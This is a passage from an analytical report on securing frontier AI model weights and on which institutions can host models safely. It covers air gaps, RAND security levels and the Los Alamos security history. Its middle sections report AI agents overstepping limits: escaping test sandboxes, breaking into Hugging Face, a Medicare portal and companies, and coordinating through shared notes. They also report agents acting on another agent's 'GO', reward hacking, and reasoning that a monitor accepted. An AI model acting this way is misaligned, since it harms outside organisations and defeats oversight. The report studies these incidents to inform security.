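The draft also sets no figure for the speed limit, because the right one depends on the model's size and the threat. Incoming data may be a bigger weakness. A model needs enormous amounts of outside text and code, any of which could contain material planted to corrupt it. The draft proposes holding this data in a separate staging area until software and, where necessary, people have checked it, but acknowledges that the best available checks do not stop sophisticated attackers. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that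 sabotage could matter even if rival states already had equally good models, because slowing a competitor's research at the wrong moment might leave that competitor permanently behind. She also asked whether a host could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, states in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the top operations of the most capable states. This is an informed opinion that does not rest on an inspection. He proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that run models without training them, which would avoid the multi-site problem at first. He estimates that full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars.

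### What each host already has

Intelligence and defence agencies start well ahead on buildings and networks. They have accredited facilities, classified networks that link them, and staff who are used to leaving their phones outside. They can also use encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified traffic, which the SL5 draft regards as stronger than commercial ones. As far as the public record shows, they lack computing capacity for AI, but this is changing. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, some of it for Secret and Top Secret work. Amazon would own those computers, so the agencies' isolation would depend partly on a company.

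AI companies have the computers to run highly capable models, but they also have customers who need access, which makes isolation harder. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), people could reach Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model in February 2026, through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Companies have more freedom with models they do not sell. A company could isolate an unreleased model and keep its older ones online, which is roughly the approach in the SL5 draft. This would slow its work, and it might lose staff. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said she thought it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to a data centre in the desert, which is why the draft allows Red Zones in cities. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, which securing a building cannot protect.

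University clusters are designed to be shared. Hundreds of researchers, often from several institutions, log in over the internet and run code that nobody else has read. In May 2020, intruders used stolen login details to get into about a dozen European supercomputers, and some of the accounts belonged to researchers at universities in other countries. The University of Edinburgh had to take its national supercomputer offline. Many universities also have a special network zone that lets large scientific files bypass the main firewall at up to 100 gigabits per second, which is fast enough to send out a terabyte in 80 seconds.

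Some universities run closed clusters for medical records or defence contracts, so isolation is possible there. But these clusters are small, and each takes machines and staff away from shared clusters. A university that wanted to isolate a frontier model would have to build or buy most of what agencies and companies already have.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 was installed at Los Alamos National Laboratory on Venado, a classified supercomputer, so a company's model now runs on an isolated government machine. OpenAI had originally described a plan to install o1 or a related model. The laboratory intended to use Venado for research on subjects such as the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats. It called the installation the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

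Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and ranked as the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer. With about 100 gigabytes of fast memory per chip, it could hold well over a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model. Training a new frontier model would be harder. xAI's Colossus data centre opened in 2024 with about 100,000 chips of a similar generation, some forty times as many as Venado. On this evidence, a weapons laboratory can run a frontier model in isolation but would depend on a company to train the next one.

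The laboratory's August 2025 announcement remains the fullest public account. It is unclear which model Venado was running in late 2026. If it was still o3, its users were several generations behind the public. Replacing a model on a classified network requires bringing in new weights on physical media, checking them and getting approval, so isolated hosts tend to run older models.

The air gap probably protected the laboratory's secrets more than it protected OpenAI's. Nobody outside could see what the weapons scientists asked the model. But a thief who wanted o3 would presumably have targeted OpenAI's own copy, which was on systems that served the public. Isolating one copy of a model's weights does little to contain the model while another copy is easier to reach.

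Anthropic had a similar arrangement for its Claude Gov models, which refuse fewer national-security requests and ran on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from accredited networks. In February 2026 the best of these models was derived from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was less capable than the commercial Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed that it did not monitor how people used the models. The isolation that kept out foreign spies also kept out Anthropic, which might have recognised misuse or odd behaviour, so only the agencies could watch for it.

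### Where companies stand on RAND's scale

No AI company has published an independent test of its security level, so the available figures are informed guesses. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart drew on her own dealings with frontier companies to estimate that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much lower. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly puts most of them at SL2 to SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research. A year after Thiergart's talk, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies at roughly SL3, based on public documents and reported lapses.

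These estimates are consistent with slow improvement, but they come from different people using different evidence, and a difference of half a level is well within the error. Published plans are also weak evidence, because a company may do more or less than it promises. Nevo noted that Google DeepMind's safety framework called for only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He suggests that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using a hostile state's methods. That would produce much better evidence than any of these estimates, at least for the officials who saw the results.

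Anthropic's February 2026 account of its own security is the most detailed from any company. Only computers that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that hold weights, and people with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Those systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, so a stolen password would not work from elsewhere. Cloud settings prevent anyone from saving weights to storage outside the protected area. A limit on outgoing data makes a large theft slower and easier to detect. The SL5 draft goes further and aims to make the theft infeasible even if nobody detects it.

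According to the account, these measures are meant to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders, so a single security level would hide the fact that Anthropic, by its own description, fell short of SL3 in that respect while using some measures that RAND associates with SL4.

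### How isolated networks fail

Governments have run isolated networks for decades, and attackers have repeatedly got into them. In 2008 somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The program on it, later called agent.btz, copied itself to every drive connected to an infected computer, and people then carried those drives across the air gap. It spread through classified and unclassified systems. NSA analysts discovered it that autumn, when it tried to contact its controllers from inside a classified network. The Pentagon banned removable drives for more than a year and spent about 14 months cleaning its computers. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, blamed a foreign intelligence agency when he disclosed the case in 2010. Officials never publicly confirmed that any secrets got out.

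Attackers have since refined the method. SC Media's *GoldenJackal threat group targets air-gapped government systems* reports that a group of uncertain origin compromised isolated machines at two government offices in Europe. When someone inserts a USB drive into an infected ordinary computer, one program hides a second program on the drive. The second program copies files from the isolated machine onto the drive, and the first sends them out when the drive is plugged back into the ordinary computer. TechFinitive's *GoldenJackal attacks prove that air-gapped security still isn’t enough* reports that the security firm ESET dated the main attacks to between May 2022 and March 2024, then found one from 2019.

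The closest public case from 2026 is in ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026), which describes intruders who stayed for up to ten years in networks with no direct internet connection, some of which ran critical infrastructure. The intruders broke into internet-facing systems and worked inwards. The networks evidently had an indirect link to the outside, so they were not air-gapped in the strict sense, and ThaiCERT does not identify the victims as governments. Breaches of strictly isolated government networks take years to become public. For example, ESET described the 2019 attack only in 2024.

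Two American breaches in November 2026 suggest that separation can also work, since the attackers seem to have taken only what was online. In the first, hackers got into a system that the CIA and at least two other intelligence bodies used to analyse public information. They apparently used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released in July. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) cited officials who said that no classified material was at risk. Days later, Associated Press' *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System but Critical Parts* (2026) reported that intruders had entered the Air Force's cloud without reaching classified or mission-critical systems. These are early statements from the hacked organisations, and after Vault 7 the CIA needed a long investigation to learn what it had lost.

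For an institution that hosts AI models, the flash drive is the more worrying precedent. The SL5 draft strictly limits network speed but allows large transfers by courier, and a pocket-sized drive can hold four terabytes. Carrying out one such drive a day moves as much data as a connection of 370 megabits per second. Weights could therefore leave an enclave limited to one megabit per second faster on a drive than over the network, unless guards check every drive and two people handle it.

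## When a model acts outside its permitted environment

A model can use its tools to reach systems that its host never meant it to access, and guards who prevent physical theft of the weights cannot stop this. The weights stay in place, and the damage may fall on an organisation with no connection to the host.

The controls that matter for keeping a model within its permitted environment are restrictions on the networks it can reach, the limits in its instructions, and supervision by someone who can stop it. Clearances and background checks do not directly prevent these incidents, and nothing suggests that dishonest staff caused those of 2026.

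Most of the known cases began as tests of hacking skill, which developers run before release to decide what safeguards a model needs. The model works as an agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and tries to break into a mock target. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in released models, because the filters would hide what the model can do. Only the sandbox and the people watching it then remain to prevent an accident.

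### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

The largest known case came from OpenAI's tests in July 2026. The main model involved was built for internal research, and the company never planned to release it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test tasks. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

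OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had weeks of warning. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, and by May 26 some had used it to get onto the internet. An internal team saw signs of both at about that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the service offline, and responders then found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

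The leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the notes or did not understand why they mattered. Jack Teixeira's unit had failed in a similar way, with different people knowing different parts of what had happened.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's alarms went off on July 19, and on July 20 its staff matched credentials the agents had collected to those stolen from Hugging Face.

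OpenAI already had software that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and looks for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is generous, because OpenAI improved the software after the incident, knowing what to look for. An earlier alert might not have helped much, since staff received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue.

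Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In another OpenAI case, which did not involve a hacking test, a research model got into a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, 2026. The model was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files.

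EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The company notified the responsible agency nearly three months after the event, and the government seems not to have known before then. The direct harm was small, but the model evidently had a working connection to outside systems, and nobody stopped it when it went past the public part of the portal. A host cannot prevent such cases just by running hacking tests more carefully.

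*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The four newest involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover them.

### Anthropic's four cases, and those at Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that the review had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found nothing else as serious.

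A contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments in all four cases. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two firms, neither of which knew about the connection.

| Model | What it reached | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
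| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Unauthorised access | Could not abort its task, then broke in |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data; deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry, then a security firm | Its harmful package ran on 15 systems; it used stolen credentials to enter the firm's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
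| Internal research model | An unrelated company's application | Unauthorised access | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of this as it happened. The registry's automatic checks removed the harmful package after about an hour, but the two victims that Anthropic had reached by late July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work that spring, but it overlooked tests, especially those run with outside firms. Staff generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

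Other developers had the same problem. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* grouped this case with earlier ones at Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. Since four leading developers were affected, a fault in one firm's procedures cannot be the whole explanation.

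### The British government's case

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government and has no product to sell, so its own incident gives some indication of whether a public host contains models better. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

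AISI found no real-world harm from the incidents, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and by alert people rather than technical barriers. Hugging Face announced its intrusion before OpenAI had linked its agents to the intrusion, and GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that the agents in the British case had broken its rules. This makes it hard to believe that the incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful models, as some commentators suspected, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

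The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was common practice in such tests, but had not told them what they must not do there. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring designed for the tests. On July 28, three days after the misbehaviour began, its security team noticed unusual traffic through general monitoring, and staff ended every run within an hour.

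The case shows that government control is not enough to prevent a model incident, but it provides almost no evidence about whether incidents are more or less frequent at government hosts. The rates at AISI and Anthropic are not directly comparable. Agents misbehaved in 8 per cent of AISI's runs, about 1,900 times the rate of break-ins found in Anthropic's first review (6 of 141,006 runs). But AISI gave its agents open internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic's headline figure covers only successful break-ins, mostly from tests that were meant to be offline. AISI detected its incident in three days, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. AISI was partly lucky, however, because the agent happened to use a kind of connection that ordinary security tools flag.

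AISI is also a poor proxy for an intelligence agency. It ran the agents on its own machines, but Anthropic and OpenAI presumably kept the weights. A model on a classified network would have no internet connection to misuse, so this accident could not happen there. The model could still access classified systems unrelated to its task, and the agency might never report it publicly.

### Causes that depend on the host

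Haste played a part at both companies. OpenAI resumed testing two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could vet them. When it stopped to check, it flagged more than 10 per cent as faulty. Commercial competition probably explains much of this haste, but AISI also fell behind without that pressure. When models improve every few months, a safety judgement can go out of date at any host that does not schedule a new one.

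Using a contractor left a gap in Anthropic's containment because neither firm verified that the test was offline. Companies hire outside testers partly for their independence and for a wider range of tests. Government agencies also rely on contractors, and Snowden worked for one, so a government host would face the same problem. Clearer rules can reduce it at any host. Anthropic now asks partners to check the isolation before every test, monitor the model live, and write limits as orders. An order such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the model finds a connection. If the model has instead been told "You do not have internet access", it may treat the connection as fake.

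Weak separation mattered most at OpenAI, where many research jobs used the same internal service and shared credentials, so agents that were supposed to work alone could find one another's notes. Agencies have more practice at dividing systems, which would probably have made this harder. But the CIA's hacking-tool developers also shared administrator passwords before the Vault 7 theft, so loose controls may be more typical of research and development teams than of companies. Shared university clusters would be especially exposed. No university appears among these cases, but few have such models to test.

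Hosts also decide which safeguards to run. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The same weights can therefore be far safer at one host than at another. Companies remove such protections mostly for tests. The US military, however, has asked for models that rarely refuse requests in everyday work, so a defence agency might run models without some of these protections all the time.

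### Causes that would follow the model

AISI's test also shows how much the outcome depends on the model, since AISI ran different models on similar exercises at the same host. It reports that agents broke the limits in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent) and 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used instructions that earlier ones had left online. Still, Mythos 5 was also responsible for the case that worries Anthropic most, which occurred in a different test with different rules.

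Both companies trace part of the problem to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training and the score reinforces that behavior. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but found a way to copy it and received a high score. OpenAI found that more complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

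Anthropic tested the link by training a model on 80 of its own environments that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is better evidence than OpenAI's trend because Anthropic changed the training and compared the results, though the attacks were simulated.

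Persistence makes this habit more dangerous. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes during the intrusion. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because a public description of the test led them to expect a stricter check than the one OpenAI used. A tester can confirm in advance that a task has a solution, but an intelligence analyst who asks a model to find a document often cannot know whether it exists.

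Agents can also prompt one another to act without permission. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that the break-in was wrong and took no part. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation although no human had given any. This could happen at any host that runs many agents together.

Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had replayed Mythos 5's run from various points and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody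 had authorised the attack.

Anthropic describes the Mythos 5 pattern as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so their figure may overstate the danger. Biased reasoning can also undermine supervision. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. Armed forces regularly run realistic exercises, which would give a model many occasions to mistake real events for simulated ones.

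An institution that receives a finished model also receives these tendencies, and may know little about the training that produced them. Isolation limits the consequences, and Anthropic is probably right that its four incidents would not have happened in properly sealed environments. However, OpenAI's agents used flaws that nobody knew about to get out of a sandbox that was supposed to keep them offline.

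### AI models as insiders in government

US agencies aim their insider-threat programmes at people. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending these programmes to AI models. It starts from the government's definition of an insider threat as the use of authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Under that definition, an agency can treat a model as a risk without first deciding whether the model has intentions.

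Models increasingly have access to sensitive defence data. The Pentagon has models on classified networks, as well as a platform called GenAI.mil that has reached more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff create on the platform may work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues' evidence that models could cause harm comes mostly from experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, leaked information or lied to their overseers. They accept that models may not behave this way in normal use. The incidents of 2026 strengthen their case because they happened on real systems, but none of the well-documented ones took place inside a defence or intelligence agency.

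Most agency rules still define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so an insider-threat office may have no clear duty to investigate a model and no agreed list of behaviour that should lead to a model losing access. Monitoring designed for people could also mislead investigators. If an agent works through an analyst's account, the logs may record only that the analyst opened the files. The developer may be unable to help. Anthropic, for example, did not monitor the use of its Claude Gov models.

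Agencies have rules for software and normally check a system's security before connecting it to a classified network. But checks for known flaws reveal little about what a model will do when it cannot finish a task. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, block harmful actions, and have procedures for withdrawing its access. Agencies would then keep verifying a model's reliability, as they do for cleared staff under continuous vetting.

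Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Models are easier to vet in some ways, because an agency can put the same model through a thousand versions of a temptation and read its reasoning each time, which it could never do with an employee. However, the threat of prison does not deter a model, and a test is less useful if the model recognises it.

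If an agency runs 1,000 copies of one model, all of them may share the same weakness, and each update could introduce a new one. Human analysts differ from one another, so only a few of them may be untrustworthy. The two-person rule would offer little protection if one copy of the model approved another's request. The second approver would have to be a human or a substantially different model, and a human could not keep up with thousands of agents unless the agency limited the rule to a few dangerous actions.

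## Security culture and the pressure to move fast

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's on-call staff during a test in June 2026, but they let the test continue. Security culture is what people do when following a rule slows them down and nobody is checking. It determines, for example, whether a researcher reports a missing drive at once or spends a week looking for it first.

At universities, the pressure to publish leads academics to overlook who else can see unpublished work. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, of breaking arms-export law. He had let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on an Air Force drone project and had taken project files to China. The rules already covered this, and the university's export-control officer had warned him.

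Competition pushes company staff to neglect precautions that delay a release without improving the product, such as live monitoring of tests or checks on a contractor's set-up. Agency staff who believe in their mission will put up with precautions such as leaving their phones at the door, but they may also excuse shortcuts that serve the mission. The CIA's inquiry into the Vault 7 theft found that the agency's cyber intelligence centre had put building hacking tools ahead of securing its own systems. Agency staff also tend not to ask whether an old rule still protects anything.

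Los Alamos was subject to both academic and military pressures for more than sixty years, because a university ran a nuclear weapons laboratory there.

### The University of California's contract

The University of California managed Los Alamos under government contracts from 1943. The government paid for the work and owned the site, while the university employed the staff. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) describes the contract that began in 1997. Under it, the university's president appointed the laboratory's director with the Department of Energy's agreement. The university's pay depended partly on performance, and outside scientists reviewed the quality of the research. Much of that pay went back into the laboratories, so a fine for poor security would have mainly reduced funding for science.

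President Clinton asked his intelligence advisers to examine the weapons laboratories in March 1999, amid reports that China had obtained American warhead designs. A panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) interviewed more than 100 witnesses in 90 days and visited five sites for its report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*.

The panel thought the laboratories had developed some of the most advanced physical security in the world. Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for every armed guard. But a foreign agent could probably have got around this security by applying for a visitor's pass and starting a conversation. Annual visits by foreigners to the main weapons laboratories had risen from 3,800 to 5,900 in about a decade, while the department's counterintelligence budget shrank. At Los Alamos, classified documents describing advanced weapons had once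 turned up on library shelves open to the public.

Few people answered for such lapses. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, was accountable to nine security organisations within the department. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, they replied, "It depends." Nine energy secretaries had served in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. A security plan from December 1990 had largely disappeared within two years, after a change of administration.

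The panel argued that the attitudes of laboratory staff would protect secrets better than any law or management structure. Many witnesses blamed the scientists' arrogance. Administrators often had only a vague idea of the research, so scientists doubted their judgement about which rules it needed. The scientists had some reason for this, because a security officer has to understand a technical conversation to recognise when someone has disclosed too much.

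This is weaker evidence against universities than it may seem. The panel found chronic problems at all the weapons laboratories, including Sandia, which was run by a subsidiary of the arms company Lockheed Martin. It mainly blamed the Department of Energy and proposed a more independent nuclear agency to oversee the laboratories. It also pointed to NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as proof that good science and respectable security can coexist. That comparison is loose, because DARPA mostly pays others to do research and neither agency designs warheads.

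### Wen Ho Lee and the missing hard drives

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American physicist at Los Alamos, became the chief suspect in the warhead investigation, and the laboratory dismissed him in March 1999. Investigators never showed that he had given China anything. They did find that he had copied nuclear weapons codes from the classified network onto portable tapes during the 1990s, and they never recovered several of the tapes. Much of the material had an intermediate label when he copied it, and officials classified it as Secret only afterwards.

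In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts, though not with passing secrets. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case collapsed after an FBI agent admitted giving the court inaccurate testimony about Lee's behaviour. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information and went free. The judge, James Parker, apologised for the way the government had held him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him.

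Lee had broken important rules for years without anyone stopping him, which suggested that nobody enforced them. The government then treated him as a spy without the evidence to prove it, which gave staff, especially those of Chinese origin, a reason to fear the people responsible for enforcement. Both failures damaged the culture at Los Alamos.

On May 7, 2000, while Lee was still in jail, members of a nuclear emergency team at Los Alamos found that two hard drives were missing from their vault. The drives held technical details of American and Russian nuclear weapons, which the team would need to disarm a stolen or improvised bomb. The department's rules did not require staff to sign such drives out. According to Arms Control Today, senior department officials learned of the loss on May 31. A wildfire had closed the laboratory for part of that time, but this does not fully explain a delay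 of more than three weeks. On June 16 the drives turned up behind a photocopier, in an area investigators had already searched twice.

Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress who reviewed the incident, could not establish where the drives had been. They recommended that the department end its "zero tolerance" policy, under which staff feared severe punishment for any lapse. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) reports that a scientist they quoted went further and proposed an amnesty. Some members of Congress, by contrast, wrote that the university was "incapable" of meeting its obligations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*.

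### The crackdown and the change of manager

The government had reformed security before the drives went missing. Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly separate agency within the Department of Energy that began work in March 2000. The department expanded counterintelligence, introduced polygraph tests and halted work at the laboratories for two days of security training. After the second scandal it added more rules, many of which also covered laboratories that did no secret work.

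John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, led a commission on the results and described them in *Science and Security at Risk*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Security officers thought scientists could not protect secrets without detailed instructions, while scientists thought the officers cared more about demonstrating compliance than about protecting secrets. Hamre considered this loss of trust itself dangerous, because security officers need scientists to explain which information matters. He compared the department's secret work to a few islands in an ocean of open science, and argued that trying to guard the whole ocean would leave the islands poorly protected.

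The crackdown also made recruitment harder. The Christian Science Monitor reported that more candidates were turning down jobs at Los Alamos and that staff were leaving its main computer-science group, partly for better-paid work in the private sector.

In July 2004 Los Alamos reported two classified disks missing, and a laser injured an intern's eye. The director stopped most work, some of it for ten months. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) puts the cost at up to $370 million. Investigators concluded in early 2005 that the disks had never existed. Someone had printed barcodes for them and entered them in the inventory. The government cut the university's fee for the year to $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released*. Even the full fee was small compared with the laboratory's budget of more than $2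 billion, so the loss is unlikely to have been a strong financial incentive.

The department then opened the contract to bids for the first time. In June 2006 a company called Los Alamos National Security took over, and it could earn more than $70 million a year in fees. The University of California kept a smaller role as one of the company's four members, alongside the engineering firm Bechtel and two other companies. Most of the staff stayed too.

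Reported security incidents at Los Alamos fell from 18 in 2005 to 4 in 2007, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* (2008). Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but measuring from 2005, the worst of five years, exaggerates the improvement. The figures also include only incidents that staff reported, and after the 2004 shutdown staff had good reason not to report them. GAO wanted more data before calling the drop a trend.

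In October 2006, four months after the handover, police searching a trailer for drugs found classified documents and a flash drive that a contract worker had taken from the laboratory. She had worked under both managers, so the theft is weak evidence about the new one. GAO's later findings are more relevant. In 2008, GAO doubted that the improvements would last, partly because the new company's fee rewarded long-term security too little. In 2009, it still had to recommend an inventory of the files on the classified network, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009).

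The new manager probably helped by reducing the amount of classified material that could be lost. It closed or merged storage sites and destroyed classified parts that nobody needed, measures that work even when attitudes stay the same. The company lost the contract in 2018 after safety failures, including a badly packed drum of radioactive waste that burst underground in 2014. Universities still have a large role in its successor, Triad, so the government evidently did not conclude that they were the problem.

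### Warnings from staff at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The *New York Times* saw the messages, and its account appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures. Outside researchers also told the *Times* that they had found bugs exposing staff communications, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

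These emails matter more than most complaints by former staff, because the employees wrote them before the intrusion and named the weakness that later contributed to it. But a large company receives many warnings, and journalists hear mainly about those that came true. Judging OpenAI fairly would require knowing how many similar warnings it acted on.

According to the Reuters account in AsiaOne, five people said that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board. One worry was how easily staff could browse the shared code repository. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He was describing the whole industry, and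 a single company that slowed down would risk losing its lead while its rivals' models remained just as exposed.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. Its recent actions partly support this. One of Reuters' sources said that the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's November 2 announcement that outside researchers would join a "security sprint".

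The Department of Energy never changed course that quickly. A company's leaders can reassign hundreds of people within weeks, without waiting for Congress or a new contract, and can move them back just as quickly. A sprint is temporary, and Reuters noted that extra security could complicate plans for a stock-market listing. The August announcement will be weaker evidence of culture than whether the engineers are still working on security after the next major release.

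### The Gladstone interviews

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, have collected highly critical testimony about company culture. They told The Washington Times (2024) that staff at leading laboratories worked on laptops in coffee shops and ran experiments on models without proper supervision. One laboratory's security official reportedly dismissed the danger of Chinese theft because no Chinese model had matched the laboratory's own. This reasoning was poor because anyone who stole a model would have reason to hide it.

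*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Insiders told the interviewers that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights and that some executives were shutting down calls for better security. Researchers at one laboratory joked that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because spies saw everything. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger but expected the government to punish them only lightly.

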